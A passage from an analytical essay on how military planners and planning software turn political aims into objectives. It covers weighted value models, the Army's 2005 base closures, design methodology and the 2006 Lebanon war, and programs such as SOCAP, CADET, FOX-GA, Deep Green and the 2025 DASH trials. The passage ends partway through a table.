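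The finished model had 134 measures, each with a curve that converted performance into a score. To find a measure's share of the total, the analysts multiplied the weights along its branch. In one of their examples, a measure has a weight of 0.45 within its task, the task has a weight of 0.7 within its function, and the function has a weight of 0.5 within the whole model, so the measure counts for about 16% of the total. The average share across all the measures is less than 1%.

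The analysis team, with several outside experts as additional evaluators, then estimated how each system would perform. A rule barred the scorers from knowing the shapes of the curves, which made it harder for them to favor a system on purpose, although the same team had helped build the curves. The officers who had written the study's papers and the group that had invented its six imagined futures each supplied weights for every future. The 11 systems that scored best with the officers' weights were all in the top 14 with the other group's.

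Jackson and colleagues concluded that no reasonable change in the weights would affect their findings. The test doesn't quite support that, because both groups belonged to the same study and the weights on the individual measures stayed the same in every future. Smith and Dyer add that Parnell and colleagues said only that they had used standard techniques, without stating the underlying assumptions about strength of preference.

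The additive form also gave higher scores to systems that did many things. A proposed "Sanctuary Base" ranked among the top five, although most of its capabilities had a range of only 500 miles. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a similar base with global range would have scored only slightly higher, since range was one measure among many. The model left out cost and the risk that a system would never work.

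### The Army's bases

The Army used the same kind of model to decide which bases to close in 2005, ranking 97 installations on 40 attributes (Department of the Army, 2005). Parnell and Trainor recount how the analysts set the weights. Three of them spent several hours deciding what "important" should mean, and settled on hard for the Army to change. Land for maneuvering tanks got a weight of 100, because the Army could hardly buy such large tracts today, while classrooms got 5. The analysts rounded every weight to the nearest five to avoid false precision.

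A senior official objected that a weight of 10 was too low for urban combat training sites, which seemed critical to the war on terrorism. The analysts replied that the Army could pay for such a site at another base, and the official accepted the figure. The low weight makes sense for choosing which land to keep, but it would be badly wrong for deciding what soldiers should practice. A planner therefore can't safely reuse weights from one decision in another.

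The Army based its decisions only partly on the scores. It treated its units' minimum needs as constraints, separate from the weights. It kept some low-ranked installations because it needed what they offered, and dropped some higher-ranked ones because it had enough of what they offered elsewhere. Senior leaders then balanced the results with military judgment.

*Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)* (Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell, 2006) reports that an independent commission accepted 95% of the Army's recommendations, which the Army expected to save $1.5 billion a year. The acceptance rate suggests that the Army could defend its choices. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because the commission saw recommendations that already included the other adjustments.

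Congress had settled the most political trade-off itself. The law requires the secretary of defense to put military value ahead of cost, as the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains. In *Base Instincts* (2025), which argues for another round, the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense blames that priority for part of the 2005 round's unexpectedly high costs. Congress has not authorized a round since, but the Army kept using its model. It used the model to compare installations when planning to inactivate ten combat brigades, according to GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2013), an audit for the Senate.

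### Inferring an enemy's objectives

A specification for war also needs the opponent's objectives, which analysts have to infer because the opponent won't take part in a weighting session. Siebert, von Winterfeldt and John (2016), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State*, tried to work out the objectives of ISIL, the group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. They analyzed interviews and presentations by 59 experts, and separately examined speeches by ISIL's leaders and material from the internet. They attributed four strategic objectives to the leaders, the first being to establish a caliphate, and studied the followers' objectives on their own.

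Siebert, who worked on a team recruited by the Pentagon, told The Week that understanding an opponent's agenda helps to defeat it. Separating leaders from followers helps with this, because an offer or threat that moves one group might not move the other. It also matters whether an objective is fundamental. An enemy that wants a town only for its tax revenue has less reason to defend it once the revenue is cut off, but an enemy that holds the town sacred has as much reason as before.

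The main weakness is the evidence, because leaders give speeches partly to recruit and frighten, and outside experts may share the same mistaken view. A list of objectives also lacks the trade-offs a planner would need to predict a choice.

Behavior can supply some of them. In the earlier missile launcher example, hiding the launchers cut the force's chance of success by 0.5 against plan A and by 0.1 against plan B. If the opponent hides its launchers against A but not against B, it considers slower firing as bad as a rise of between 0.1 and 0.5 in the force's chance of success. This inference holds only if the opponent made the same estimates and was free to choose. It might have left the launchers in the open because it had no time to move them.

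### Who may set the weights

Keeney holds that values are subjective and that no real decision has a universally correct alternative, according to the Alliance for Decision Education's *Your Decisions, Llama-Powered Cement Mixers, and the Lever to Ultimate Freedom*. If so, being skilled at analysis doesn't give anyone the authority to set the weights. Staff planners can estimate that a strike would cause 120 deaths, but in a democracy, elected leaders should judge how many lives trade is worth.

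In practice, analysts influence that judgment. In the base study, the Army's leaders approved the position of each attribute in the analysts' table, but the analysts had already decided that "important" would mean hard to change. In the Air Force study, students and faculty supplied the values of a service 30 years in the future.

In Parnell and Trainor's procedure for groups, each member divides 100 points among the objectives, and those with unusual answers explain them. The members vote again until they agree on the order of the objectives, then average their weights and discuss the remaining differences. If they still disagree, the analysts record the disagreement and test whether it changes the result. Parnell and Trainor find that it often doesn't, but in the strait example a difference of 0.05 is enough to change the result.

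Leaders could give ranges instead of exact weights. *A Case Study In SISMAUT Using BRAC 2005 Military Value Analysis* (Carlson and Scherer, 2006) used the Army's base data to demonstrate software that handles imprecise preferences. In the strait example, suppose leaders keep the weight on other countries at 0.2 and agree that the weight on trade should be between 0.47 and 0.6. Strike wins throughout that range, so they don't need to agree on an exact weight. If their range is 0.4 to 0.55, the planner should return both plans.

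### Aims that leaders will not trade

An additive function lets enough of one good thing make up for the loss of any other. Some leaders would reject that for certain aims, such as preventing the use of nuclear weapons. A programmer could give such an aim strict priority, so that the planner compares plans by their effects on trade only when their nuclear risk is equal.

Strict priority works badly when every plan carries some risk. Suppose one plan opens the strait with an 11 in 100,000 chance of nuclear use, and another leaves it closed with a 10 in 100,000 chance. A planner that ranks avoiding nuclear use first would choose the second plan, however small the difference in risk. Leaders could instead set a limit, such as 1 in 1,000, which both plans meet. But setting a limit also requires judging how much risk the other aims are worth, and the planner would then accept a plan just below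 the limit and reject one just above it.

Rules about the force's own conduct are easier to make absolute, because leaders can fully follow a rule about what their forces try to do. A program can remove every action that targets a hospital from the set it searches, much as the Army kept its minimum requirements out of the weighting. A rule that no hospital may be damaged would raise the problem of risk again, since an action aimed at something else could still damage one.

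### Whether unstated weights are hidden weights

Leaders have reasons to leave their priorities open, including coalition politics and fear of blame. Decision analysts reply that a leader who refuses to state weights only hides them, because any choice between plans implies a trade-off. In the example, strike gains 32 percentage points more traffic than escort, but it causes 80 more deaths and brings in one more country. Even if nobody does the calculation, a leader who orders the strike accepts at least 2.5 deaths for each percentage point gained.

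Jackson and colleagues make a related case against having experts rank options without criteria, which they call the "bunch-of-smart-people-around-a-table" approach. It is quick, but other people can't reproduce the ranking or trace the reasons for it. If weights are written down, critics can at least dispute them.

The slogan overstates what the arithmetic shows. The order to strike shows that a point of traffic was worth at least 2.5 lives to the leader, but not whether it was worth three or 300. Lindblom would add that the leader may have had no view, and so no weight to hide, until the two plans were side by side. The order might also have rested on something outside the model, such as a promise to an ally.

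Stated weights are more useful across several decisions. Suppose that a month later the same leader rejects an operation that would add 20 points of traffic but lose 40 lives, with no effect on other countries. Rejecting it implies that a point is worth less than two lives, and no fixed set of weights in the example fits both choices. An analyst would call the choices inconsistent. The leader could soundly reply that the importing countries had refilled their oil reserves by then, so extra traffic mattered less. But that would mean the straight-line score for trade was wrong, which nobody would have noticed without comparing the two choices.

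The analysts' reply is strongest when software makes the choice, because a program that adds up scores needs weights, while a person can choose without having any in mind. Rather than fix one set of weights, programmers can have the program search for the best plans under many sets and report where the ranking changes. Leaders would then have to decide whether a point of traffic is worth more than 3.4 lives, which they can do for this strait without committing to a weight for the next one.

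## Design methods that reject a fixed problem statement

Every formal method of planning starts from a list of objectives, and leaders can weigh lives against trade only if both are already on it. In the 1990s, a group of Israeli officers began to argue that most of the work in a complex conflict is deciding what the problem is, and that staff planners who accept the problem as given may solve the wrong one. Their method and the American methods derived from it are known as design.

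In this literature, a frame is a set of assumptions about what kind of situation people are in and which facts matter. *Frame Reflection* (2013) argues that between 2003 and 2005, American generals in Iraq framed the aftermath of major combat as a conventional military operation and ignored the signs of an insurgency. A contributor to Small Wars Journal compares detailed planning to a chess player who plans only for the pieces on the board. That player could be excellent at chess and still be unprepared for a rival who bribes the referee.

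### Naveh's method

The Israeli brigadier general Shimon Naveh and his colleagues developed Systemic Operational Design at the Operational Theory Research Institute, which he led. The Israeli military had set up the institute in the mid-1990s. They took Ludwig von Bertalanffy's idea, from biology, that the parts of a system make sense only in relation to the whole. Their reading lists also included architects such as Christopher Alexander and the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari.

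*Systemic Operational Design* (Przybyło, 2023) describes the method's division of labor as similar to that of a building project. A "strategic sponsor" gives a directive that is often ambiguous. An "operational architect" translates it into military objectives, and "tactical artisans" carry these out with largely fixed tools. An American colonel who presented the method in 2005 said its purpose was to "understand and modify strategic guidance". The architect may therefore ask the sponsor to change the directive.

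The architect's team works through seven structured discussions, called discourses, which move from the broad to the narrow. The team can return to an earlier one at any time. The examples from the mined strait are illustrations:

| Discourse | What the team works out | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| System framing | What the directive means and where the situation's boundaries lie | The mining is part of a quarrel over fishing grounds |
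| Rival as rationale | How the opponent sees the world, and the tensions within its system | Coastal towns lose income while the strait is closed |
| Command as rationale | Whether the existing command structure suits the task | Nobody directs both the ships and the diplomats |
| Logistics as rationale | Whether the existing resources suit the task | The minesweepers depend on one allied port |
| Operation framing | An operation that fits the directive and the earlier findings | Reopen local trade before the oil route |
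| Operational effects | Which tensions to exploit, and what would require a new design | The towns press their government to stop mining |
| Forms of function | Tasks for the staff planners | Sweep a lane for coastal traders |

In system framing, the team writes down how it understands the directive. A staff planner who started from "clear the channel" would probably never have considered the towns.

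### How the US Army adapted it

Naveh brought the method to the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies in January 2005, as the war in Iraq was turning into an insurgency. *Art of Design* (Ryan, Schifferle and colleagues, 2010), a textbook for the school's students, reports that eight students learned the method and used it that May in Unified Quest, an Army war game. Another team used effects-based operations, and a third used the Army's standard planning process. The students recommended disrupting the enemy indirectly, without military force, which impressed several senior officers because it was so different. The textbook doesn't report whether the recommendation would have worked better.

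Przybyło reports that the students had mixed views of the method after practicing it on two Second World War campaigns, the Allied landings in North Africa and the recapture of the Philippines. They thought it gave them a richer understanding of each campaign, but they found its language hard to understand. The planners who received their finished designs had trouble turning them into plans, and the rest of the organization gained little from what the designers had learned.

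The Army kept the idea and simplified the vocabulary. General Mattis, who had banned the terms of effects-based operations from his command in 2008, endorsed design the next year, writing that "planning is incomplete without design". According to Design Observer's *Design Thinking Comes to the U.S. Army*, in March 2010 the Army added a chapter on design to its planning manual, which defines design as a way to understand "complex, ill-structured problems" and develop approaches to them. The U.S. Army's *Unleashing Design*, published that spring, described Naveh's version as too complicated for most commanders and promised a relatively simple one for "any level, in any situation".

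The Army later renamed it Army Design Methodology. A handbook by Greer, Banach and colleagues (2018), *An Integrated Planning System*, describes its three parts:

- The environmental frame describes the current situation and the desired future one, including the people involved and how they affect one another.
- The problem frame describes the tensions and conflicts that stand between the two situations. It usually contains a set of problems instead of one.
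- The operational approach outlines the general actions that should deal with those problems, often as lines of effort.

The staff records all three in drawings and prose, along with its assumptions and ways of checking whether they still hold. Detailed planning starts from these products. If the situation changes enough, the staff reframes by replacing all three parts. Greer and colleagues consider reframing inevitable in a long war because adversaries adapt. According to The Lightning Press' *Army Design Methodology (ADM)*, the staff also reframes when the current approach is no longer feasible or acceptable.

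Some of Naveh's admirers dislike the simpler versions of his method. The article *Self Disruption* calls the method a groundbreaking invention but compares many later attempts to the children's game in which a whispered word changes as it passes from player to player.

### The 2006 war in Lebanon

In April 2006, the chief of the Israeli general staff, Dan Halutz, signed a new doctrine that borrowed from Systemic Operational Design. In July, Israel went to war with Hezbollah and did not achieve its goals. In *A Case Against Systemic Operational Design* (2009), Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College, calls the method a major reason for the failure. He also blames overreliance on air power and, like Mattis, effects-based operations.

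The most specific criticism concerns the language of headquarters' orders, which told units to "render the enemy incoherent" or make the enemy feel "chased down". Ron Tira, an Israeli reserve officer whom Przybyło quotes, said that field commanders were used to being told what to occupy and what to blow up, so they didn't know what to do with such orders and couldn't judge how well they were doing. Naveh himself said that his method was "not intended for ordinary mortals". In formal terms, "occupy the ridge" is a goal condition that a lieutenant can check by looking, but there is no test for "render the enemy incoherent".

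Some American defenders of the method answer that the Israeli military had already dropped it. Vego reports their claim that the military's new leaders rejected the method in early 2006 in favor of effects-based operations, shelved the plans based on it and retired its proponents. He replies that Naveh himself called his theory the core of the new doctrine. Both accounts could be largely true if the doctrine kept Naveh's vocabulary after the people who could explain it had left.

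Przybyło's figures fit that reading. The institute taught the method to only 105 officers, in six courses that ended in 2002, and about half of them were still serving when the war began. Israel's state comptroller found that the institute had published nothing on its doctrine between 1993 and 2005. The institute's head said this was because the field's language changed too often. Few officers could therefore have learned Naveh's ideas from him directly or explained an order to a puzzled battalion commander. The doctrine ran to 170 pages, and officers had about three months to learn it.

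The evidence about the orders is thin. Przybyło takes Tira's account from an interview by the historian Matt Matthews, whose study of the war is popular in American military education. The Strategy Bridge's *Thinking Critically* objects to a course that used Matthews as its only source, and argues that an error of strategy matters much more than an error of planning. Israel's leaders were also slow to realize they were in a war, and years of policing the Palestinian territories had left the troops badly trained for one. Confusing orders probably made things worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

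Vego also writes that the Israeli military abandoned the method after the war. It did keep design, which an Israel Defense Forces document (IDF, 2015) describes as a learning process for the chief of staff and the commanders of major headquarters, meant to direct planning. Limiting design to these commanders should keep the abstract discussion away from battalions, although Tira says the 2006 terms were also meant for senior headquarters and spread downward anyway.

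### Whether planning should start from the end

Vego's deeper objection, which doesn't depend on Lebanon, is that planning should begin with what the force must ultimately accomplish and work backward through intermediate objectives. Naveh's followers prefer to begin with current conditions and find the next feasible step, treating the end state as a distant aiming point. They say people can't know the ideal end but can usually tell better from worse.

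Vego's method and the forward method differ mainly in whether they need a goal condition, since machine planners can search in either direction. Vego's method needs one. The forward method can work with a ranking of nearby situations, much as a hiker in fog can keep walking uphill without knowing where the summit is. Vego worries that this method may stop at a situation that is better only than those nearby, but planning backward from the wrong goal is no better.

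Vego adds that good staff planners have always reconsidered their objectives when a situation changes drastically, and that no evidence from outside Israel shows the new method succeeding. He is right about the evidence, since Greer and colleagues collected practices that Army units found useful, and the war game compared recommendations without testing them.

Later defenders say that reconsidering objectives doesn't go far enough. Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer, wants to build reflection on the military's own assumptions into its decision-making. In *Beyond the Pale*, he describes modern military institutions as single-loop learners, a term from research on organizations. A single-loop learner corrects its actions when they fail, whereas a double-loop learner also questions the assumptions and goals behind them.

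### Reframing as a change of the planning problem

In symbols, a planning problem is:

*P* = (*V*, *A*, *f*, *G*)

A machine planner takes as given the variables *V*, the actions *A*, their results *f* and the goal condition *G*. Leaders who revise their ends change only *G*. Reframing can replace all four, including *V*, which determines what the planner can represent.

In his 2009 assessment of the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal called for a change of this kind. He wrote that the strategy could not focus on seizing terrain or destroying insurgent forces, and that "our objective must be the population". Suppose, with invented figures, that a district has 100 insurgents. In the original model, the number of insurgents is the only variable and the goal is to reduce it to zero. Each month the force can raid, which removes ten insurgents, or patrol the villages, which removes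 four. Raids would reach the goal in ten months and patrols in 25, so the planner chooses raids.

A new frame adds a variable, the number of households hostile to the force. It starts at 100, and every 20 hostile households supply one recruit a month. A month of raids makes another 20 households hostile, while a month of patrols wins 20 back. The number of insurgents now develops as follows:

| End of month | Raids, original model | Raids, new model | Patrols, new model |
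|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 101 |
| 3 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 85 | 95 |
| 10 | 0 | 95 | 75 |
| 20 | 0 | 190 | 35 |

With raids, recruits eventually outnumber losses and the insurgency grows. Patrols look worse for most of the first year but clear the district in month 29. The original planner could not discover this even by searching every sequence of raids and patrols, because its model leaves out the effect of raids on recruitment.

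The program could even learn from experience and still get the wrong answer. Suppose three months of raids have reduced the number of insurgents by 12 instead of the expected 30. The program could correct its estimate to four per raid and forecast 22 more months of raiding. This is single-loop learning, because the program has adjusted a number in *f* without changing *V*.

The new frame may also change the goal. If *G* becomes "no hostile households", patrols achieve it in five months, with 95 insurgents still in the district.

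Programmers would struggle to avoid reframing by including every variable from the start. Just 40 yes-or-no variables allow more than a trillion states, and staff planners would have to estimate how each action affects each variable. The list would also leave out anything nobody had thought of.

### What software could contribute

The simplest job for software is to monitor the assumptions that Army Design Methodology already has staffs write down. If a staff assumes that a raid removes ten insurgents, a program can report after the first month that the figure was five. The program can't determine from this whether the staff made a poor estimate or framed the problem poorly.

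A more ambitious program would propose other frames. Hostile households could explain the shortfall, but so could fighters crossing the border in growing numbers, with five in the first month, six in the second and seven in the third. Both explanations fit the first three months exactly, but they call for different actions. To tell them apart, the program could suggest that the force switch to patrols in month 4. The household model would then predict five new insurgents in month 7, and the border model would predict 11.

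To find out whether a program does this well, researchers could invent a conflict with a hidden variable and give the same early reports to the program and to teams of officers. Each would propose up to five frames, with forecasts. Without the limit, a program could list 500 variables and almost always include the right one. The researchers would then check whether any frame included the hidden variable and whether that frame's forecasts were more accurate than the original model's. The conflict has to be fictional because a language model trained on histories of Iraq could identify the insurgency from those histories instead of inferring it from the reports. Since a staff that reframes after every surprise will never finish a plan, some of the cases should have no hidden variable.

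Forecasts can show that hostile households belong in the model, but not whether the force is there to protect those households or only to defeat the insurgents. A program that proposes a frame should therefore list any change to *G* separately and leave the decision to political leaders.

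## Programs that search for courses of action

Most planning software searches within a fixed frame for a course of action that reaches the goal. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built programs that do this by breaking goals into tasks, by evolving plans and selecting them by score, and by simulating many possible futures. They all need an objective before they can start. How much of the political guidance a program can take into account depends on the form of that objective and on who wrote it.

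### Breaking goals down with stored methods

SIPE-2, a planner from the research institute SRI International, works from methods that programmers have stored in advance. Each method names a goal it can achieve, the conditions under which it applies, the resources it uses, and the smaller goals or actions that replace the original goal. For the mined strait, two methods might look like this:

```
Goal:          protect shipping
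Applies when:  the database lists at least one threat
Replace with:  for each threat T: counter T

Goal:          counter T
Applies when:  T is a missile battery; a friendly air base is in range
Uses:          one squadron
Replace with:  move the squadron to the base; strike T
```

If the database lists three batteries, the first method creates three goals, and the second turns each into two actions. SIPE-2 expands every goal at one level before starting the next. After each level it checks for conflicts, such as two strikes that need the same squadron, and it stops when only actions remain.

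SIPE-2 counts the goal as achieved once it has planned the steps in the method, without separately testing whether shipping is safe. If nobody stored a method that deals with insurers, the plan will leave them out and the program will still report success.

In January 1992, SRI demonstrated a military version called SOCAP at US Central Command and the Pentagon. Desimone's *SOCAP* explains that a commander or staff officer would enter a "list of goals that match mission statement", along with assumptions and limits such as the rules of engagement. Skidmore's *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2* reports that the top goal in the demonstration was to protect a country's territory against its neighbors. SOCAP turned this political aim into a list of enemy threats in two steps, first choosing a type of mission, such as a show of force, and then listing the threats. It then set a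 goal of countering each threat, assigned forces to those goals, and planned the forces' transport.

SOCAP's plans contained 100 to 200 actions, but Desimone reports that the developers had tested it on only one scenario, from a military staff college. SOCAP also countered each threat separately, even when one larger force could have dealt with several small enemy units that were close together.

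A later experiment used SOCAP to turn air objectives into tasks. Bienkowski (1996), in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*, describes the scenario, in which a northern neighbor is massing troops near a demilitarized zone. Allied forces are to respond without provoking a wider war, and a broader campaign is to follow if the neighbor invades. The researchers expressed the difference between the two phases partly as rules:

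| Limited response | Broader campaign |
|---|---|
| No strikes within 5 km of civilian population centers | No strikes within 2 km, except on nuclear, biological and chemical targets |
| No targets more than 200 km from the demilitarized zone | No such limit listed |
| No attacks on troop concentrations | No such limit listed |

A program can check these rules easily, but they only approximate the aim. A strike 190 km beyond the zone could enrage the neighbor's leaders more than one at 210 km, depending on what it hit. The researchers, not a political leader, decided what would count as provocative.

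O-Plan, a planner from the University of Edinburgh, also refines goals level by level. In *Domain-Specific Criteria to Direct and Evaluate Planning Systems*, Gil, Hoffman and Tate proposed connecting it to a program that would evaluate its plans and suggest improvements. A separate layer above the planner would set the task. Both programs would use the same criteria, the planner to guide its search and the evaluator to judge the results. Gil, Hoffman and Tate hoped to get more varied options than the usual three: a small force, a massive force, and a little force sent in the hope that it would be enough.

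Their example was the evacuation of civilians from a foreign country. They listed 23 relevant factors, including whether the American public would support the operation, but gave formulas for only five, all logistical. For instance, communications rate as good if the plan uses one location, acceptable with two and bad with three or more. They listed another 16 factors, among them world reaction and "Political, Economic, and Social Factors", as ones that evacuation planners normally don't consider.

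### CADET and the commander's sketch

CADET, an Army planning tool from the early 2000s, starts further down the hierarchy. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET's input as an electronic version of the sketch and written statement of a course of action that a commander already produces. Together they contain two to 20 high-level tasks, such as an attack along a certain route to destroy a certain battalion.

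CADET expands these tasks into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds. It adds 10 to 20 actions at a time, then schedules them, finds routes, and estimates losses and supplies before adding more. The steps depend on one another because a longer route uses more fuel and may bring a unit to a crossing after the enemy has arrived.

The program also plans for the enemy's reactions. When it adds an action, a stored rule may supply a likely reaction, and another rule a counteraction. In the strait, sweeping mines might trigger missile fire at the minesweepers, and the force would then keep aircraft ready to strike the launchers. CADET stops at the counteraction because its designers found that planning further ahead added detail without making the plan more useful. It doesn't compare alternative moves as a chess program does. The opponent in the earlier example could hide its launchers,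 but CADET would prepare for that only if somebody had written a rule for it.

When no plan for the port problem could meet both the fuel limit and the deadline, the machine planner returned nothing. CADET would finish the plan anyway and highlight the limits the plan broke. Its designers had noticed that users often found a way around a broken limit or accepted the risk. The commander can therefore see and judge the risk, which Lykke represented as the tilt of a stool.

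The designers tested CADET on five brigade attacks from Army exercises. Nine officers graded its plans alongside those of human staffs. To reduce bias, the researchers rewrote some of the human plans in a machine's style and added human touches, such as spelling errors, to some of CADET's. Kott and colleagues report that the plans were of comparable quality. CADET's took about 0.4 person-hours each, including light editing by a retired officer but not the time needed to enter the sketch, against an estimated 16 for a human staff. Because the officers judged the plans on paper, the test shows that CADET's plans looked sound to professionals, but not whether they would have won.

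Kott and colleagues rejected game theory for CADET, partly because a game-theoretic program would devise its own strategy, and the plan had to follow the commander's. CADET therefore can't assess whether the tasks it starts from are the right ones.

### Breeding plans against a score

In 1999, Jerry Schlabach, Caroline Hayes and David Goldberg published FOX-GA, which uses a genetic algorithm to plan Army maneuvers. A genetic algorithm starts with a set of varied plans and gives each a fitness score. It keeps the plans that score best, combines parts of them, makes a few random changes, and repeats this for many generations. If one plan sends two battalions through the hills and another sends both along the coast, a combination might send one each way.

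FOX-GA scores each plan by running it against an enemy force in a simple war game. Detailed simulations could take hours to assess a single plan, and the algorithm has to assess thousands, so the designers wrote one that was faster but less accurate. They also changed the selection step to preserve variety, because a genetic algorithm tends to end up with many near copies of its best plan, which would give a commander no real choice.

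In this approach the objective is the fitness function. A simple one would be:

*F* = *T* − *wL*

Here *T* is the terrain gained in kilometers, *L* is the number of soldiers lost, and *w* is how many kilometers one soldier is worth. Suppose the force at the strait lands troops to push the missile batteries out of range. With invented figures and *w* = 0.5:

| Plan | Terrain gained | Losses | Fitness |
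|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 30 km | 40 | 10 |
| Hills | 24 km | 20 | 14 |
| Across a neutral neighbor's territory | 30 km | 25 | 17.5 |

The program picks the route through the neutral country, which could bring that country into the war. Neither *T* nor *L* measures that risk, so the algorithm would keep the border crossing and generate more plans that include it.

No value of *w*, the weight on losses, makes the program choose the hills. The neutral route scores higher than the hills whenever *w* is below 1.2. Above 1.2 the hills score higher, but every plan then has a negative score, so the program would do better to stay on the beach.

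A programmer could remove every plan that crosses the border, or subtract a penalty for crossing it. With *w* = 0.5, any penalty above 3.5 would switch the choice to the hills. Setting the penalty that high means treating a border violation as worse than losing seven more soldiers, which is a judgment for political leaders. Keeping a variety of plans would not solve the problem, because ten quite different plans could all cross the same border.

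### Simulating many futures

Deep Green, a program that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started in the late 2000s, was meant to help a commander during a battle as well as before it. The commander would sketch options on a map and explain them aloud, and software would turn the sketches into plans, asking questions where something was unclear. A simulator would then play each side's options against the other's and produce a branching set of possible futures. Another component would compare these futures with reports from the battlefield, drop those that no longer fit, and warn the commander when the battle was heading toward a branch that had no plan.

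The number of branches grows quickly. If each side has three options at every decision and each clash can go two ways, one round produces 18 futures and three rounds produce 5,832. Reports keep the number manageable by changing the probabilities. Suppose the program puts the chance that the opponent is hiding its launchers at 0.3, and then a patrol finds none in the open. If that would happen 80% of the time with hidden launchers and 20% of the time otherwise, the chance rises to:

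(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The commander would now want an option for hidden launchers. Having one is an advantage over following a single plan that the staff chose at the start, but the Army never fielded the complete system.

The commander supplied Deep Green's objective, mostly through the options themselves. The simulator could estimate how likely each future was, but judging whether a future was good or bad also required a measure of value. A battle simulator can calculate losses and ground held, but somebody has to add a measure of what a neighboring government will think of the result.

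### Programs that criticize a plan

Software can also check a course of action that a person has written. In the late 1990s, DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases program had several teams build these programs, called critiquers. George Mason University's critiquer, which was related to Disciple-COG, compared plans with principles of war such as surprise. The team behind INSPECT, the air-plan checker, built another.

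*A Problem-Solving Method for Plan Evaluation and Critiquing*, by Blythe and Gil, describes the general method behind that critiquer. The method checks for faults such as a task with no assigned unit, a company working outside its own area, or a supply plane on an attack mission. It also adds up fuel and time use. Across three kinds of planning, it covered about 75% of the criteria that concerned a plan's structure and resources.

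One check tests whether a goal has enough support by adding the weights of the tasks that contribute to it and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose an air strike, jamming and shelling all help to silence a battery, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the threshold is 6. A plan that uses the strike and shelling passes with 7, while one that uses jamming and shelling fails with 5. Unlike a strict test for unnecessary tasks, this check allows backups, but somebody has to supply the weights.

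The critiquer can report that no task serves an objective, or that an objective has already been met. But it takes the objectives from the plan's author, so it has no basis for reporting that one is a poor interpretation of the political guidance.

### The 2025 trial at Nellis

In September 2025, the US Air Force compared newer planning software with human planners at a Las Vegas site that belongs to a unit from Nellis Air Force Base. The trial was the third in a series called DASH. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the software, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems they worked on included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, and protecting a drifting Navy ship.

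*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators rated 97% of the best tool's solutions viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's solutions.

The speed is impressive, but the two percentages aren't a fair measure of skill because they compare the best of several tools (97%) with people in general (48%). Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organizers also put the human planners under deliberate stress and outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

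The human planners and the software received the same 20 or so pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. But the company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and, in the words of the colonel in charge, "translated all the narratives". The program therefore seems to have received the commander's objective as rewritten by the company's staff. The trial can't show how much of the 97% was due to their work. Another trial could test this by giving the human planners the cleaned-up material too, or by giving the software only the original pages.

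*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that "viable" essentially meant that a plan could work with the available fuel and forces, which is close to doctrine's test of feasibility. A plan could be viable in this sense and still require greater sacrifices than leaders would accept. The colonel also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

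The previous trial, that July, shows why the form of the objective matters more as software gets faster. In an hour, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems of matching weapons to targets, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than a commander can read. The colonel told DefenseScoop that the software could rank its solutions by the commander's intent. Whoever turned the intent into a ranking therefore strongly influenced which options a commander would see. The software was about as accurate as people, but a Space Force general cautioned that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

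*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later trial in the series, in which a member of the Space Force led a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers.

### Taking the objective from the order

A design published in April 2026 would automate the translation that the company did by hand at Nellis. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose that a language model read the order from the higher headquarters, extract the assigned task and the purpose, and infer any further tasks that they require. In one of their examples, the task is to secure an objective, the purpose is to let other forces pass through, and an implied task is to secure the road.

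Other software would combine maps, weather and enemy sightings into a current picture. The system would then generate courses of action, test them against the enemy's likely plan in a war game, and rank them by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Park and colleagues want it to explain its ranking to the commander. They say mission analysis needs more precision than any other stage, because a mistake there leads to flawed plans. Their paper describes a design and reports no test of how often the model would interpret an order correctly.

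### Why commanders seldom used the early programs

In the early 1990s, Skidmore wrote that the US military had no program in operational use that generated plans. This was partly because the software was slow and partly because officers wanted to run the planning themselves. When Bienkowski's team showed SOCAP to two air planners from the Pentagon in 1995, one of them, a colonel, was uncomfortable about handing control to a "black box". The researchers thought he would accept an automatic planner if it explained its decisions in military terms and let people override them.

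The programs also needed constant upkeep. Most of the officers who saw SOCAP asked how they could update its methods or write new ones, and Desimone explained that each change might disrupt the existing methods. Kettler, Hingst and colleagues, in *Toward a Living Web of Plans*, add that many tools assumed a single central plan, a standard program for everyone, and a great deal of expert knowledge. In practice, many headquarters write separate plans in ordinary office software. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined two possible uses of decision software and found that the main obstacle was getting data out of individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

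DART, a scheduling program from the same research effort as SOCAP, did better. It helped staff at US Transportation Command check whether troops and cargo would arrive on time, and Skidmore reports that they used it in their daily work. People still wrote the plan, and the objective was a list of arrival dates, so the staff could easily see whether DART was right.

Adoption is now speeding up. Richards and Arrington report that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds.

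### Why the objective stayed tactical

None of these programs received its objective directly from a political leader:

| Program | Form of the objective | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
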